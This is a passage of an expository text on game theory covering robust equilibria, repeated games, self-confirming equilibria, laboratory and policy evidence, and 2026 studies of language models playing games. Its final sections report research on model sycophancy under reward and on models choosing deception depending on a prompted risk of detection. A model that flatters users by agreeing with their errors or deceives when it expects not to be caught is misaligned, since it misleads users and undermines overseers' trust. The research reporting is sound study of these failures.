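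If people stand in a line, each neighbour sees exactly one signal that you do not, however large r is. That signal has the same role as the last message. If taking the risk requires enough confidence, doubt about that signal spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and everyone plays safe despite being almost certain that conditions are good. On a two-dimensional grid, the number of signals that your neighbour sees and you do not grows with r, and you can predict the average of many signals even though you cannot predict a single one. When r is large, there are therefore equilibria in which people very probably take the risk in good conditions and play safe in bad ones.

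### Which predictions survive every small doubt

Fudenberg and colleagues asked whether *some* nearby game supports a given equilibrium. In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked whether *every* nearby game has an equilibrium close to that equilibrium, counting a game as nearby if its payoffs are very probably as modelled.

For many games, a potential function can identify an equilibrium that passes Kajii and Morris's test. The function assigns a number to each outcome, and when one player alone switches actions, the number changes by exactly that player's gain or loss. According to *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025), a Nash equilibrium always passes the test if it is the only one to maximise a potential function.

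In Lizzi and Joanna's game under good conditions, let the potential be 0 when both play safe, and let ℓ be the loss from taking the risk alone. If one of them takes the risk, the potential falls to −ℓ. If the other follows, she gains 2, which raises the potential to 2 − ℓ.

| Loss from taking the risk alone | Confidence needed | Potential of joint risk | Equilibrium that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
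| 4 | 2/3 | −2 | both play safe |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | both take the risk |

The threshold is ℓ = 2, where a player needs a confidence of exactly 1/2. The lost message mattered so much because it left Lizzi just under 50 per cent sure of Joanna, which is too little when the loss is 4 but more than enough when it is 1. When the loss is 1, Lizzi can take the risk whenever she has sent a message, and Joanna whenever she has received one.

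*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) allows a wider range of doubts. It shows that when a player has several rationalizable actions, a small change in the player's beliefs, including beliefs about others' beliefs, can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. That action then remains the only one under any further change that is small enough, whereas having several rationalizable actions is not stable in this way.

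The email exchange did this for the safe action. A different chain of beliefs does it for the risky one, even when the loss is 4. Suppose that players come in types numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Type 0 gains 2 from the risky action whatever happens. Every other type has the usual payoffs, knows that conditions are good, and thinks that the other player is one type lower with probability 0.7 and one type higher with probability 0.3. Type 1 expects type 0 to take the risk, so taking it is worth at least

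0.7 · 2 − 0.3 · 4 = 0.2,

and type 1 takes it as well. Type 2 then has the same reason, and so does every type above.

Type 1,000 and Lizzi after a thousand messages are both sure that conditions are good, sure that the other player is sure, and so on through hundreds of steps. An analyst who asked what they believe could hardly tell them apart. But the only rationalizable choice is to take the risk for type 1,000 and to play safe for Lizzi.

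This does not contradict the finding that joint safety survives when the loss is 4, because Kajii and Morris require the unusual payoffs to be rare from the start. If the types' beliefs came from a common prior, each pair of neighbouring types would be 3/7 as likely as the pair below it. The pair that includes type 0 would have a probability of 4/7, so someone with unusual payoffs would be present more often than not. Weinstein and Yildiz consider only a player's current beliefs, not how likely the player was to end up with them.

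Their theorem implies that a prediction is robust to small mistakes about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. A refinement of rationalizability, such as an equilibrium concept, therefore adds no robust predictions.

The theorem assumes that almost any payoffs are conceivable, because the chain must start with a type like type 0. That type could not exist if everyone knew that nobody could gain from taking the risk alone. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers this assumption stronger than necessary in many settings. *Robust multiplicity* (2018), another reply published in *Theoretical Economics*, departs from the standard assumptions about players' beliefs. It identifies types for whom several actions remain rationalizable after any small change, so an analyst may select one of those actions as a robust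 prediction. In one class of environments, every strict equilibrium is robust.

Morris and Ui extend the question to models in which the players are already uncertain about payoffs. In their example, two people each choose α or β without knowing what kind of day it is. On half of all days, each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. On the other half, these payoffs are reversed. Each player expects 1/2 whatever they both choose, so every pair of choices is an equilibrium.

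The possible days are numbered from 0, each slightly less likely than the one before. Day 0 has a small probability ε. On that day α is best for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 wants to differ from him. On odd days the choices should match, and on later even days they should differ. Player 1 can identify day 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and player 2 cannot tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3. Both still think that the two ordinary kinds of day are almost equally likely.

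Each player always thinks the lower of two possible day numbers is slightly more likely, and this determines their choices in turn. Player 1 chooses α on day 0. Player 2, who thinks day 0 slightly more likely than day 1, chooses β. Player 1 chooses β on days 1 and 2 because he thinks day 1 more likely and wants to match player 2. Player 2 chooses α on days 2 and 3 because she thinks day 2 more likely and wants to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium they succeed every time, although neither ever knows much about what kind of day it is.

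As ε shrinks, this behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium of the original model, as if a go-between who knew the day had told each player what to do. It does not approach any equilibrium in which the two choose independently, so upper continuity fails for such equilibria when the nearby games can differ in what the players know. Morris and Ui therefore treat correlated equilibria as candidate predictions, and prove that those which maximise a potential function survive these small changes to the game.

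### Patience and the last round

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates only if she puts a probability of at least 1/(2δ) on her partner playing grim trigger. At δ = 0.6 this threshold is 0.83, and at δ = 0.5 she has to be certain. Below 0.5, no belief is enough. The threshold behaves like the shopkeeper's when x falls to 0.

No punishment is harsher than the grim trigger, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. However, two partners who take turns can sustain some cooperation with less patience. In odd rounds Ann cooperates and Bob defects, in even rounds they swap, and if either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0, 5, 0, 5, and so on, which averages 5δ/(1 + δ) per round. Defecting instead gives 1 per round. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium when 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/4.

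| δ | Always cooperating | Defecting against a grim trigger | Taking turns, for the player about to cooperate | Refusing to take one's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 2.60 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 3 | 3.04 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.24 | 3 | 4.04 | 0.97 | 1 |

If the players do not randomise, lowering δ from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces their best combined payoff from 6 per round to 5. Each would forgo the 2 gained by defecting today only if they expected more than 3 per round in the future, and they cannot both get that. Taking turns is still an equilibrium when δ falls further to 0.26, but it is worth less.

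A known last round removes both kinds of cooperation, whatever δ is. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, whatever happened earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This holds whether the game has ten rounds or ten million, so the equilibria of finite games do not approach those of the infinite game as the number of rounds grows.

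Roy Radner showed in 1980 that cooperation can return in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where each player's average payoff per round may be up to ε below the best available. Suppose that two players both use grim trigger for 100 rounds without discounting. Either player's best deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 2 in total, or 0.02 per round. Playing grim trigger is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium whenever the game has at least 2/ε rounds.

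Allowing approximate equilibria also restores the link between finite and infinite games. If any equilibrium of the infinite game is cut off after N rounds, the missing rounds contribute at most 5δᴺ to each player's average payoff per round, so no player can gain more than that by deviating from the shortened strategies. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, this bound is about 0.026.

One weakness of ε-equilibrium is that a gain of 0.02 per round looks negligible at the start, but a player who reaches the last round can gain 2 with a single choice and has no obvious reason to pass it up. Tolerating small losses is also different from allowing small doubts about rationality. Germano and Zuazo-Garin consider a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3.99 each and defecting on a cooperator pays 4. Both players cooperating with certainty is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01, but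 only an irrational player would cooperate. If the players share a prior and each always assigns a probability of at least 0.95 to the other being rational, the probability that both cooperate is at most 0.05 · 0.05, or 1 in 400.

Doubt about the partner's type is a more persuasive reason for cooperation in a long finite game. Suppose that each player is a grim trigger with probability 0.01 and that everyone else plans to defect throughout. Someone could instead cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in the last round regardless. Over N rounds this earns 2N − 2 more than permanent defection against a grim trigger, and 1 less against anyone else. It is the better strategy if

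0.01(2N − 2) > 0.99,

which means N of at least 51. From 51 rounds on, a 1 per cent doubt is enough to stop universal defection from being an equilibrium. In a game of ten rounds the doubt would have to exceed 5 per cent.

The order of limits therefore matters. Fudenberg and colleagues keep the game fixed and let the doubt vanish, so only Nash equilibria of the original game can survive. They point out that the reputation literature instead keeps the doubt fixed while the game gets longer, which can produce outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game.

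In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a slight change in players' beliefs can make any feasible payoffs of an infinitely repeated game the only rationalizable ones, provided they give each player at least what that player could secure alone. This holds even if the players must believe that the payoffs of each round and the discount factor are common knowledge. No refinement can therefore robustly narrow the set of equilibria.

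### What a modeller can predict

What an analyst can safely conclude depends on which assumptions she doubts. If she doubts only the exact payoffs, she can rely on any equilibrium in which each player would clearly lose by deviating. She should be wary of one that depends on a tie, like joint R in the two-player game with payoffs of 1 and 0.

Suppose each player knows their own payoffs but may doubt the others'. *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (Dekel and Fudenberg, 1990) shows that rationality alone then justifies deleting weakly dominated strategies once, and after that repeatedly deleting only strictly dominated ones. In the L/R game, this procedure predicts R, because the first round deletes the price war, and L then yields 2 while R yields a certain 3. In the founder's game, the first round deletes inviting the investor and then abandoning the project. Declining is then never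 better for the investor than joining, but it is equally good if the founder works alone, so the procedure keeps it, and working alone remains possible. Backward induction would also delete declining, but even a small doubt about the founder's payoffs invalidates that second deletion of a weakly dominated strategy.

Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, separate doubts about payoffs from doubts about extra information. When everyone knows the payoffs but the players may have seen signals unrelated to the payoffs, like the go-between's cards, the analyst has to allow for every correlated equilibrium if the players share a prior, and for every rationalizable action if they do not. Formenti notes that less informative feedback widens the range further.

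She can often say more about beliefs than about outcomes. In the L/R game with x between 0 and 3, she cannot infer from the payoffs whether shopkeepers will stay out, but she can infer that those who do think a price war has a probability of at least 1 − x/3, and that raising x will never persuade a cautious shopkeeper to open a branch. If she can ask the shopkeepers what they expect, or pay one of them to open a branch and see what happens, she no longer has to rely on theory alone to choose between the equilibria.

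## Evidence from laboratories, economic policy and language models

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and records how everyone responds, so she can calculate how much more each subject could have earned from a different choice. An analyst who watches shopkeepers in a real town can only guess at this amount.

### Losses that players could notice

In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (1997), Levine and Fudenberg measured how far real play was from equilibrium in three experiments where subjects earned less than they could have. They asked how much of the shortfall was compatible with what the subjects had been able to learn. They distinguished knowing losses, which players can work out from their own experience, from unknowing losses, which players would discover only by trying something else.

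The notation of self-confirming equilibrium makes the split exact. Player i's total loss from a strategy sᵢ is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available against the others' true play. The knowing loss is the smallest shortfall that remains under any belief μᵢ that is correct at the information sets i reaches with sᵢ:

min over μᵢ of [max over s′ᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, μᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, μᵢ)].

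The rest of the total loss is unknowing. Knowing losses are all zero in a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium, and both kinds of loss are zero in a Nash equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg found average losses of $0.03 to $0.64 per player in games with stakes of $2 to $30.

In the ultimatum game, a well-known case, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so backward induction predicts that the proposer keeps nearly everything. In the laboratory, offers are closer to an even split, and some responders refuse ungenerous ones. The following table gives illustrative figures for a sum of $10.

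| Offer | Share of proposers | Responders who accept | Proposer's average payoff | Proposer's unknowing loss | Responder's knowing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 100% | $5.00 | $0.95 | $0 |
| $4 | 30% | 95% | $5.70 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| $3 | 20% | 85% | $5.95 | $0 | $0.45 |

A responder who refuses $3 knows that she is giving up $3. A proposer who always offers $5 has never seen how people react to less. He can believe that they would all refuse, so his knowing loss is zero, although he would earn $0.95 more on average by offering $3. The average unknowing loss across all proposers is $0.55, which is 3.7 times the responders' average knowing loss of $0.15. Fudenberg and Levine report that unknowing losses were three to five times as large as knowing losses in the real experiments.

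In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing doubles the pot, but if the other player then stops, the player who continued gets less than they would have by stopping. In a four-move version, the pot starts at $0.50 and whoever stops takes four fifths of it.

| Who stops | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, at the first move | $0.40 | $0.10 |
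| Player 2, at the second move | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Player 1, at the third move | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Player 2, at the fourth move | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Player 2 does best to stop at the fourth move, so player 1 should stop at the third, and so on back to the first. But in the laboratory, play ends at the first move less than 3 per cent of the time. One reason is that some player 2s give money away at the fourth move, taking $1.60 instead of $3.20. If a share g of player 2s do this, player 1 expects 0.80 + 5.60g dollars from continuing at the third move, which is more than the $1.60 from stopping when g is above 1/7.

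Suppose g is 1/5, and nine in ten player 2s continue at the second move. A player 1 who always continues then expects

0.9 · 1.92 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 1.75

dollars. One who stops immediately gets $0.40, and nothing he sees tells him about the other $1.35. Fudenberg and Levine report that the unknowing losses of people who dropped out too soon were seven times the losses of the altruists at the end.

### Ignorance or fairness

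Many economists explain these results by people's dislike of unfair treatment and enjoyment of being generous. Fudenberg and Levine agree that such preferences are why backward induction fails in both games, since responders who refuse money and player 2s who give it away know what they are doing. But Fudenberg and Levine consider the effect of ignorance about what others would do to be about five times as large, measured by the money at stake.

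That comparison is less clear than it looks, because the method counts a loss as "unknowing" whenever ignorance could explain it. A proposer who knows that most people would accept $3, but offers $5 out of a preference for equal shares, also shows an unknowing loss of $0.95. The unknowing loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss due to ignorance, and the knowing loss is a lower bound on the loss due to other motives.

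The ratio also doesn't measure how much each kind of loss explains, since one kind can create the other. In the centipede game, stopping early is a mistake only because some people are generous at the end. If nobody were, and everybody knew it, stopping early would be the right choice.

An experimenter could separate the motives by telling proposers how often responders accept each offer. Proposers who had been ignorant would then offer less, while those who wanted to be fair would not. Later experiments have addressed this problem. In 2006, James Andreoni and Emily Blanchard tested subgame perfection separately from fairness in ultimatum games, and in 2019, Astrid Gamba and Tobias Regner studied how mistrust persists among people learning to play the centipede game.

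Without such help, subjects have little chance to correct a false belief. They could test it by asking for a nickel more each time, as Hahn's firms could with their prices, but Fudenberg and Levine point out that subjects usually play only about ten rounds and that estimating the refusal rate for a single offer takes several rounds. If a quarter of responders refused $3, a proposer who offered it three times would still have a 42 per cent chance of seeing no refusal.

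### A policy that exposes its own mistake

Governments have more time to learn than laboratory subjects, but they can also hold mistaken beliefs for longer. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how his colleagues used statistics to advise governments. He argued that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt, a point now known as the Lucas critique.

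Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4 units. The dictator takes all 4 units under a high tax and 1 unit under a low tax. She commits to a policy in advance, perhaps by requiring a vote of parliament to raise taxes. A war breaks out half the time.

| Policy | What the peasant does | Peasant's average payoff | Dictator's average revenue |
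|---|---|---|---|
| Always a low tax | plants | 3 | 1 |
| High tax only in wartime | plants | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Always a high tax | eats the seed | 1 | 0 |

The wartime tax is the best of the three for the dictator. Generations later, an econometrician finds in the records that revenue was 1 in low-tax years and 4 in high-tax years. He recommends a high tax every year. The peasant learns of the change and stops planting, and revenue falls to zero.

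The econometrician's figures are correct, but he wrongly assumes that the peasant would go on planting. Moving in small steps would not have warned him either. If emergencies justified the high tax in a share w of years, the peasant would plant as long as 3(1 − w) is at least 1, so up to w = 2/3. Until then revenue would rise steadily, as 1 + 3w, to 3. Each increase in w would seem to confirm his theory, until one took w above 2/3 and the peasant stopped planting.

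But once the dictator adopts his advice, the mistake is obvious, and she can go back to the old policy. The government that never tried lower taxes made the opposite error, and nothing exposed it. Michael Woodford has argued that Lucas's original critique covers this second case too. Lucas told Fudenberg and Levine that he had mainly been concerned with inaccurate econometric models and had not been thinking of the distinction at the time.

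A mistaken belief can do harm for years even when acting on it produces evidence against it. Suppose a government cares only about the present year and is as confident in a new policy as if it had already seen α successes and β failures. If the policy then fails every year, the government drops it after about α − β years. This takes about one year if the government starts with the equivalent of 3 successes and 2 failures, and about ten if it starts with 30 and 20, although its initial estimate of the chance of success is 60 per cent in both cases.

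In Fudenberg and Levine's simulations of choosing between an old and a new option, impatient players lost more by underrating a good new option than by overrating a bad one. Patience can reverse this, because experimenting with a good option yields high payoffs. In one pair of cases, the new option's true average payoff is 0.9 or −0.9, and the player's first estimate is −0.2 or 0.2, respectively. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the player who underrates the good option scores 0.965 out of 1, and the player who overrates the bad one scores 0.706.

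### Inflation and unemployment

Misreading the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high, can lead a government into two errors. If it takes the curve for a permanent trade-off, it may raise inflation in the hope of more jobs. Lucas complained in 1976 that this idea had gone from an obvious fallacy to the cornerstone of economic policy. According to Fudenberg and Levine, the case for permanent inflation has hardly been made since the mid-1970s, as one would expect of a mistake that is revealed by acting on it. But a government that already has high inflation may keep it for fear that lowering it would raise unemployment, and so leave that belief untested.

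Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha modelled American inflation using such beliefs in *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (2006). In Fudenberg and Levine's simplified version, a policymaker chooses high or low inflation, and a representative consumer then chooses high or low unemployment. The policymaker gets 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. The consumer would choose low unemployment in either case, so the policymaker would get 3 from low inflation and 2 from high inflation.

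Suppose the policymaker thinks that if she cut inflation, unemployment would stay low with probability q. She expects 1 + 2q from low inflation and 2 from high inflation, so she keeps inflation high if q is below 1/2. She then gets 2 in every round, as she expected, and never learns that she could have had 3. (Fudenberg and Levine give her payoff as 1, but the payoffs they state add up to 2.) As in the tax example, a Nash equilibrium gives the same outcome but is a less plausible explanation of it.

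Sargent, Williams and Zha argue that a self-confirming equilibrium in which the government misperceives the Phillips curve cannot adequately explain why American inflation accelerated in the 1970s or why it fell dramatically in the 1980s. In their full model, the government uses Bayesian learning to update its mistaken view of the curve as data accumulate. They argue that this version explains many details of American monetary policy and inflation in both decades, and they use a related model to study hyperinflation and monetary reform in South America.

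The historical evidence therefore favours models in which a government's false beliefs change over those in which they last. This evidence is weaker than a laboratory result, because a model whose beliefs can change every year has more freedom to fit the data than one with fixed beliefs, and nobody can test how a better-informed government would have acted in the 1970s.

*Escaping Nash Inflation* (2002), by In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Thomas Sargent, gives another reason why a self-confirming equilibrium might not last. The self-confirming equilibrium in their model has the same path as a Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable. The government repeatedly comes to believe an exaggerated version of the natural rate hypothesis, the theory that inflation has no lasting effect on unemployment, and temporarily leaves the equilibrium.

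### Language models that predict and then plan

Economists have to infer a government's beliefs from its policies. With a language model, researchers can write the rules and the history of play into the prompt, run thousands of rounds, and in some cases examine the model's internal state. Three studies from 2026 use these methods to test the theory.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, by Enoch Kang, adapts Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem. The original theorem assumes that players choose an exact best response to their beliefs as a whole. Language models pick their outputs partly at random, so Kang considers players who draw one theory about the opponent from their current beliefs and best respond to that, much as in Thompson sampling.

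If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this rule costs a player at most the probability that two separate draws would give different theories. A player who gives one theory a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 loses at most

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18,

and with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 the bound is about 0.02. The loss disappears as the player becomes certain. To guarantee that this happens, Kang assumes that the player starts with a finite list of theories that includes the true one, that every theory gives every action at least some minimum probability, and that play keeps producing evidence against the wrong ones. The theorem also excludes games like matching pennies, for which Norman's impossibility result still holds.

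Kang then had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five games under three procedures, with 20 matches of 200 rounds for each combination. Under the first procedure, the model chooses an action directly. Under the second, it predicts the opponent's next move and responds to the prediction. Under the third, it picks a theory of the opponent's whole strategy from a list, and the procedure simulates candidate strategies against that theory and selects the one that earns the most. The table gives the percentage of rounds 161 to 180 in which both players' actions fitted an equilibrium. On the left, any equilibrium Kang identified counts. On the right, only one particular cooperative equilibrium counts, and the prompt told each player to expect the other to follow it.

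| Game | Any: choose | Any: predict | Any: plan | Specified: choose | Specified: predict | Specified: plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 92.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60.0 | 100 | 87.8 | 0 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Price promotions | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 |
| Helper and recipient | 64.5 | 100 | 97.2 | 0 | 0 | 93.3 |
| Seller of uncertain quality | 0 | 100 | 89.8 | 0 | 0 | 93.5 |

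The test in the left half of the table is easy to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, both joint cooperation and joint defection count, so two players tossing coins would score 50. The same is true of every other game except price promotions. The model that simply chose an action therefore did only slightly better than chance in three games and never reached an equilibrium in the other two.

Kang's explanation is that following a cooperative equilibrium requires a player to think about future rewards and punishments, which only the third procedure does. Two results do not fit this explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects cooperation and considers only the next round should defect, earning 5 instead of 3. The predicting model cooperated every time, so it was not following the rule that the theory attributes to it. In the battle of the sexes, meeting the other player at either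 place is a best response within a single round, so a player who predicted correctly and chose the best response to that prediction would have followed the specified equilibrium, but the model never did.

In a third experiment the players did not know the payoffs and saw only their own, with random noise added. The noise was large enough for a single observation to reverse the order of two closely matched outcomes about a quarter of the time. The planning procedure still followed the specified equilibrium in 71 to 98 per cent of late rounds, while neither of the other procedures exceeded 5 per cent. Its list of possible payoffs included the true ones, at the centre of the range, which gave it some help.

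Kang concludes that reasoning models can reach equilibrium without special training. The experiments support this for a model inside a procedure that does the planning for it. They test only one model playing against itself, so they provide little evidence about how differently built agents would interact.

### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose lists of theories, unlike the planning procedure's, do not include the true one. It uses an extension of Berk–Nash equilibrium, the concept for players whose every theory is wrong, to analyze sycophancy, a language model's habit of agreeing with users who are mistaken.

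Suppose a model can agree with a user's error or correct it. Raters reward agreement with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The model wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1, as if raters wanted either agreement or honesty. It believes that agreement succeeds with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

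θ = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree when θ is above 1/2.

| True reward for agreeing | True reward for correcting | θ if it always agrees | θ if it always corrects | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | keeps doing whichever it started with |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | switches back and forth |

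In the third row, correction succeeds more often than agreement, but a model that always agrees predicts a success rate of 0.6, observes that rate, and estimates that correction would succeed only 40 per cent of the time. This is an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium. In the fourth row, each action produces evidence that the other is better, so only a mixture could be stable, with agreement in a quarter of cases, much like the mixed prices of Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist. A model without the false assumption would correct the user whenever p_H is greater than p_S, but this model is sure to do so only if p_H is above 1/2 and p_S is below it.

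Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They tested every combination of 10 values for each reward probability, using 10 random seeds per combination. In each run, a model made 50 choices in a row, seeing its 10 most recent results each time. The models rarely agreed with errors when only correction was rewarded, and nearly always did when only agreement was rewarded. Results varied widely when both reward probabilities were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

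The pattern matches the theory, but much simpler learners would produce something similar. A player with no beliefs about raters, who repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure, would switch in about 69 per cent of rounds with the rewards in the last row of the table, and in only 27 per cent with those in the third row. This player does not fully explain the results, because it would agree with errors 20 per cent of the time in the first row, where the tested models almost never did. Still, frequent switching is not enough to show that a model believes agreement and honesty to be opposites.

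A second experiment concerned deception. An honest action paid 10. A deceptive one paid 100 if it went undetected and −100 if not, so deception was worthwhile only if the probability of detection was below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45.

Xu and colleagues varied the true probability from 0 to 1 and used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) to set the range of risks the model would consider.

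| Risks the prompt allowed for | What the models did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | deceived nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | deceived some of the time, less often as the true risk rose |
| 0.9 to 1 | almost never deceived, even when there was no risk |

If the true risk is 0.8, a model that can only consider risks up to 0.1 expects a payoff of 80 from deceiving but gets −60 on average. The losses appear in its data, but no risk it can consider explains them. Its mistake is more like the monopolist's than the shopkeeper's because every round produces evidence against it. The cautious models are like the shopkeeper. They never try deception, so they get no evidence of when it would have raised their payoff, which in this case is what their designers would want.

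Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe, because changing the rewards is not enough. The experiment does not fully support this, because the models got their beliefs from instructions. A model told that the risk is at most 10 per cent may keep deceiving because it is following its prompt, and a belief acquired in training might be easier or harder to change. The result for the middle range is also a weak test of the theory, which allows both actions there and so would have been compatible with almost any rate of deception.

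### Beliefs that do not reach the action

Nash, self-confirming, subjective and Berk–Nash equilibria make different assumptions about beliefs, but all assume that players choose what is best given their beliefs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested that shared assumption by examining the internals of the language models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

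The language models played repeated two-by-two games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, three-player poker with twenty cards, and the Chameleon, a word game in which one player must hide that they don't know the secret word. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied the models' beliefs by asking the models directly and by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from the language model's internal activity just before it acts.

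In four of five comparisons the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, so the models seemed to have formed better beliefs than they could express. The larger models' probes identified the opponent's type more than 75 per cent of the time when the prompt described two types by how often each played A or B, but less than 65 per cent of the time when identifying the type took two steps of reasoning. The probes' beliefs also followed Bayes' rule less closely as the games went on. The correlation between the actual changes in belief and those the rule prescribes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-by-two games, and by the third turn of the other two. The convergence theorems depend on merging of opinions, which requires updating that stays reliable however long the game lasts.

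Sobotka and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to push their beliefs in a chosen direction. In the two-by-two games, this moved play towards the action that fitted the new belief in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the intervention did no better than chance.

The models' choices also depended on the order of actions in the prompt, which their beliefs do not explain. A model often chose the best response to its own belief with a probability above 0.9 when that action was listed first, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was listed second. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise the models' payoffs.

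In Levine and Fudenberg's terms, a player who fails to best respond to their own belief suffers a knowing loss. The laboratory estimates of these losses are lower bounds because researchers could not observe the subjects' beliefs and had to assume whichever beliefs made their choices look best. A probe measures a language model's beliefs more directly, but it shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when choosing. If the probe identified the wrong part of the model's internal activity, altering that part would have little effect on play even if the model always acted on its beliefs.

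The prompt for the two-by-two games also told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. Kang's results suggest that this matters, since the same model went from 0 to 100 per cent in two games when it had to predict before acting. All three studies used small or older models, and the strongest ones available at the end of 2026 may connect beliefs and actions more reliably. In Kang's most successful procedure, the model only had to guess the opponent's strategy, and the procedure then found the best response, the step that Sobotka and colleagues found unreliable.
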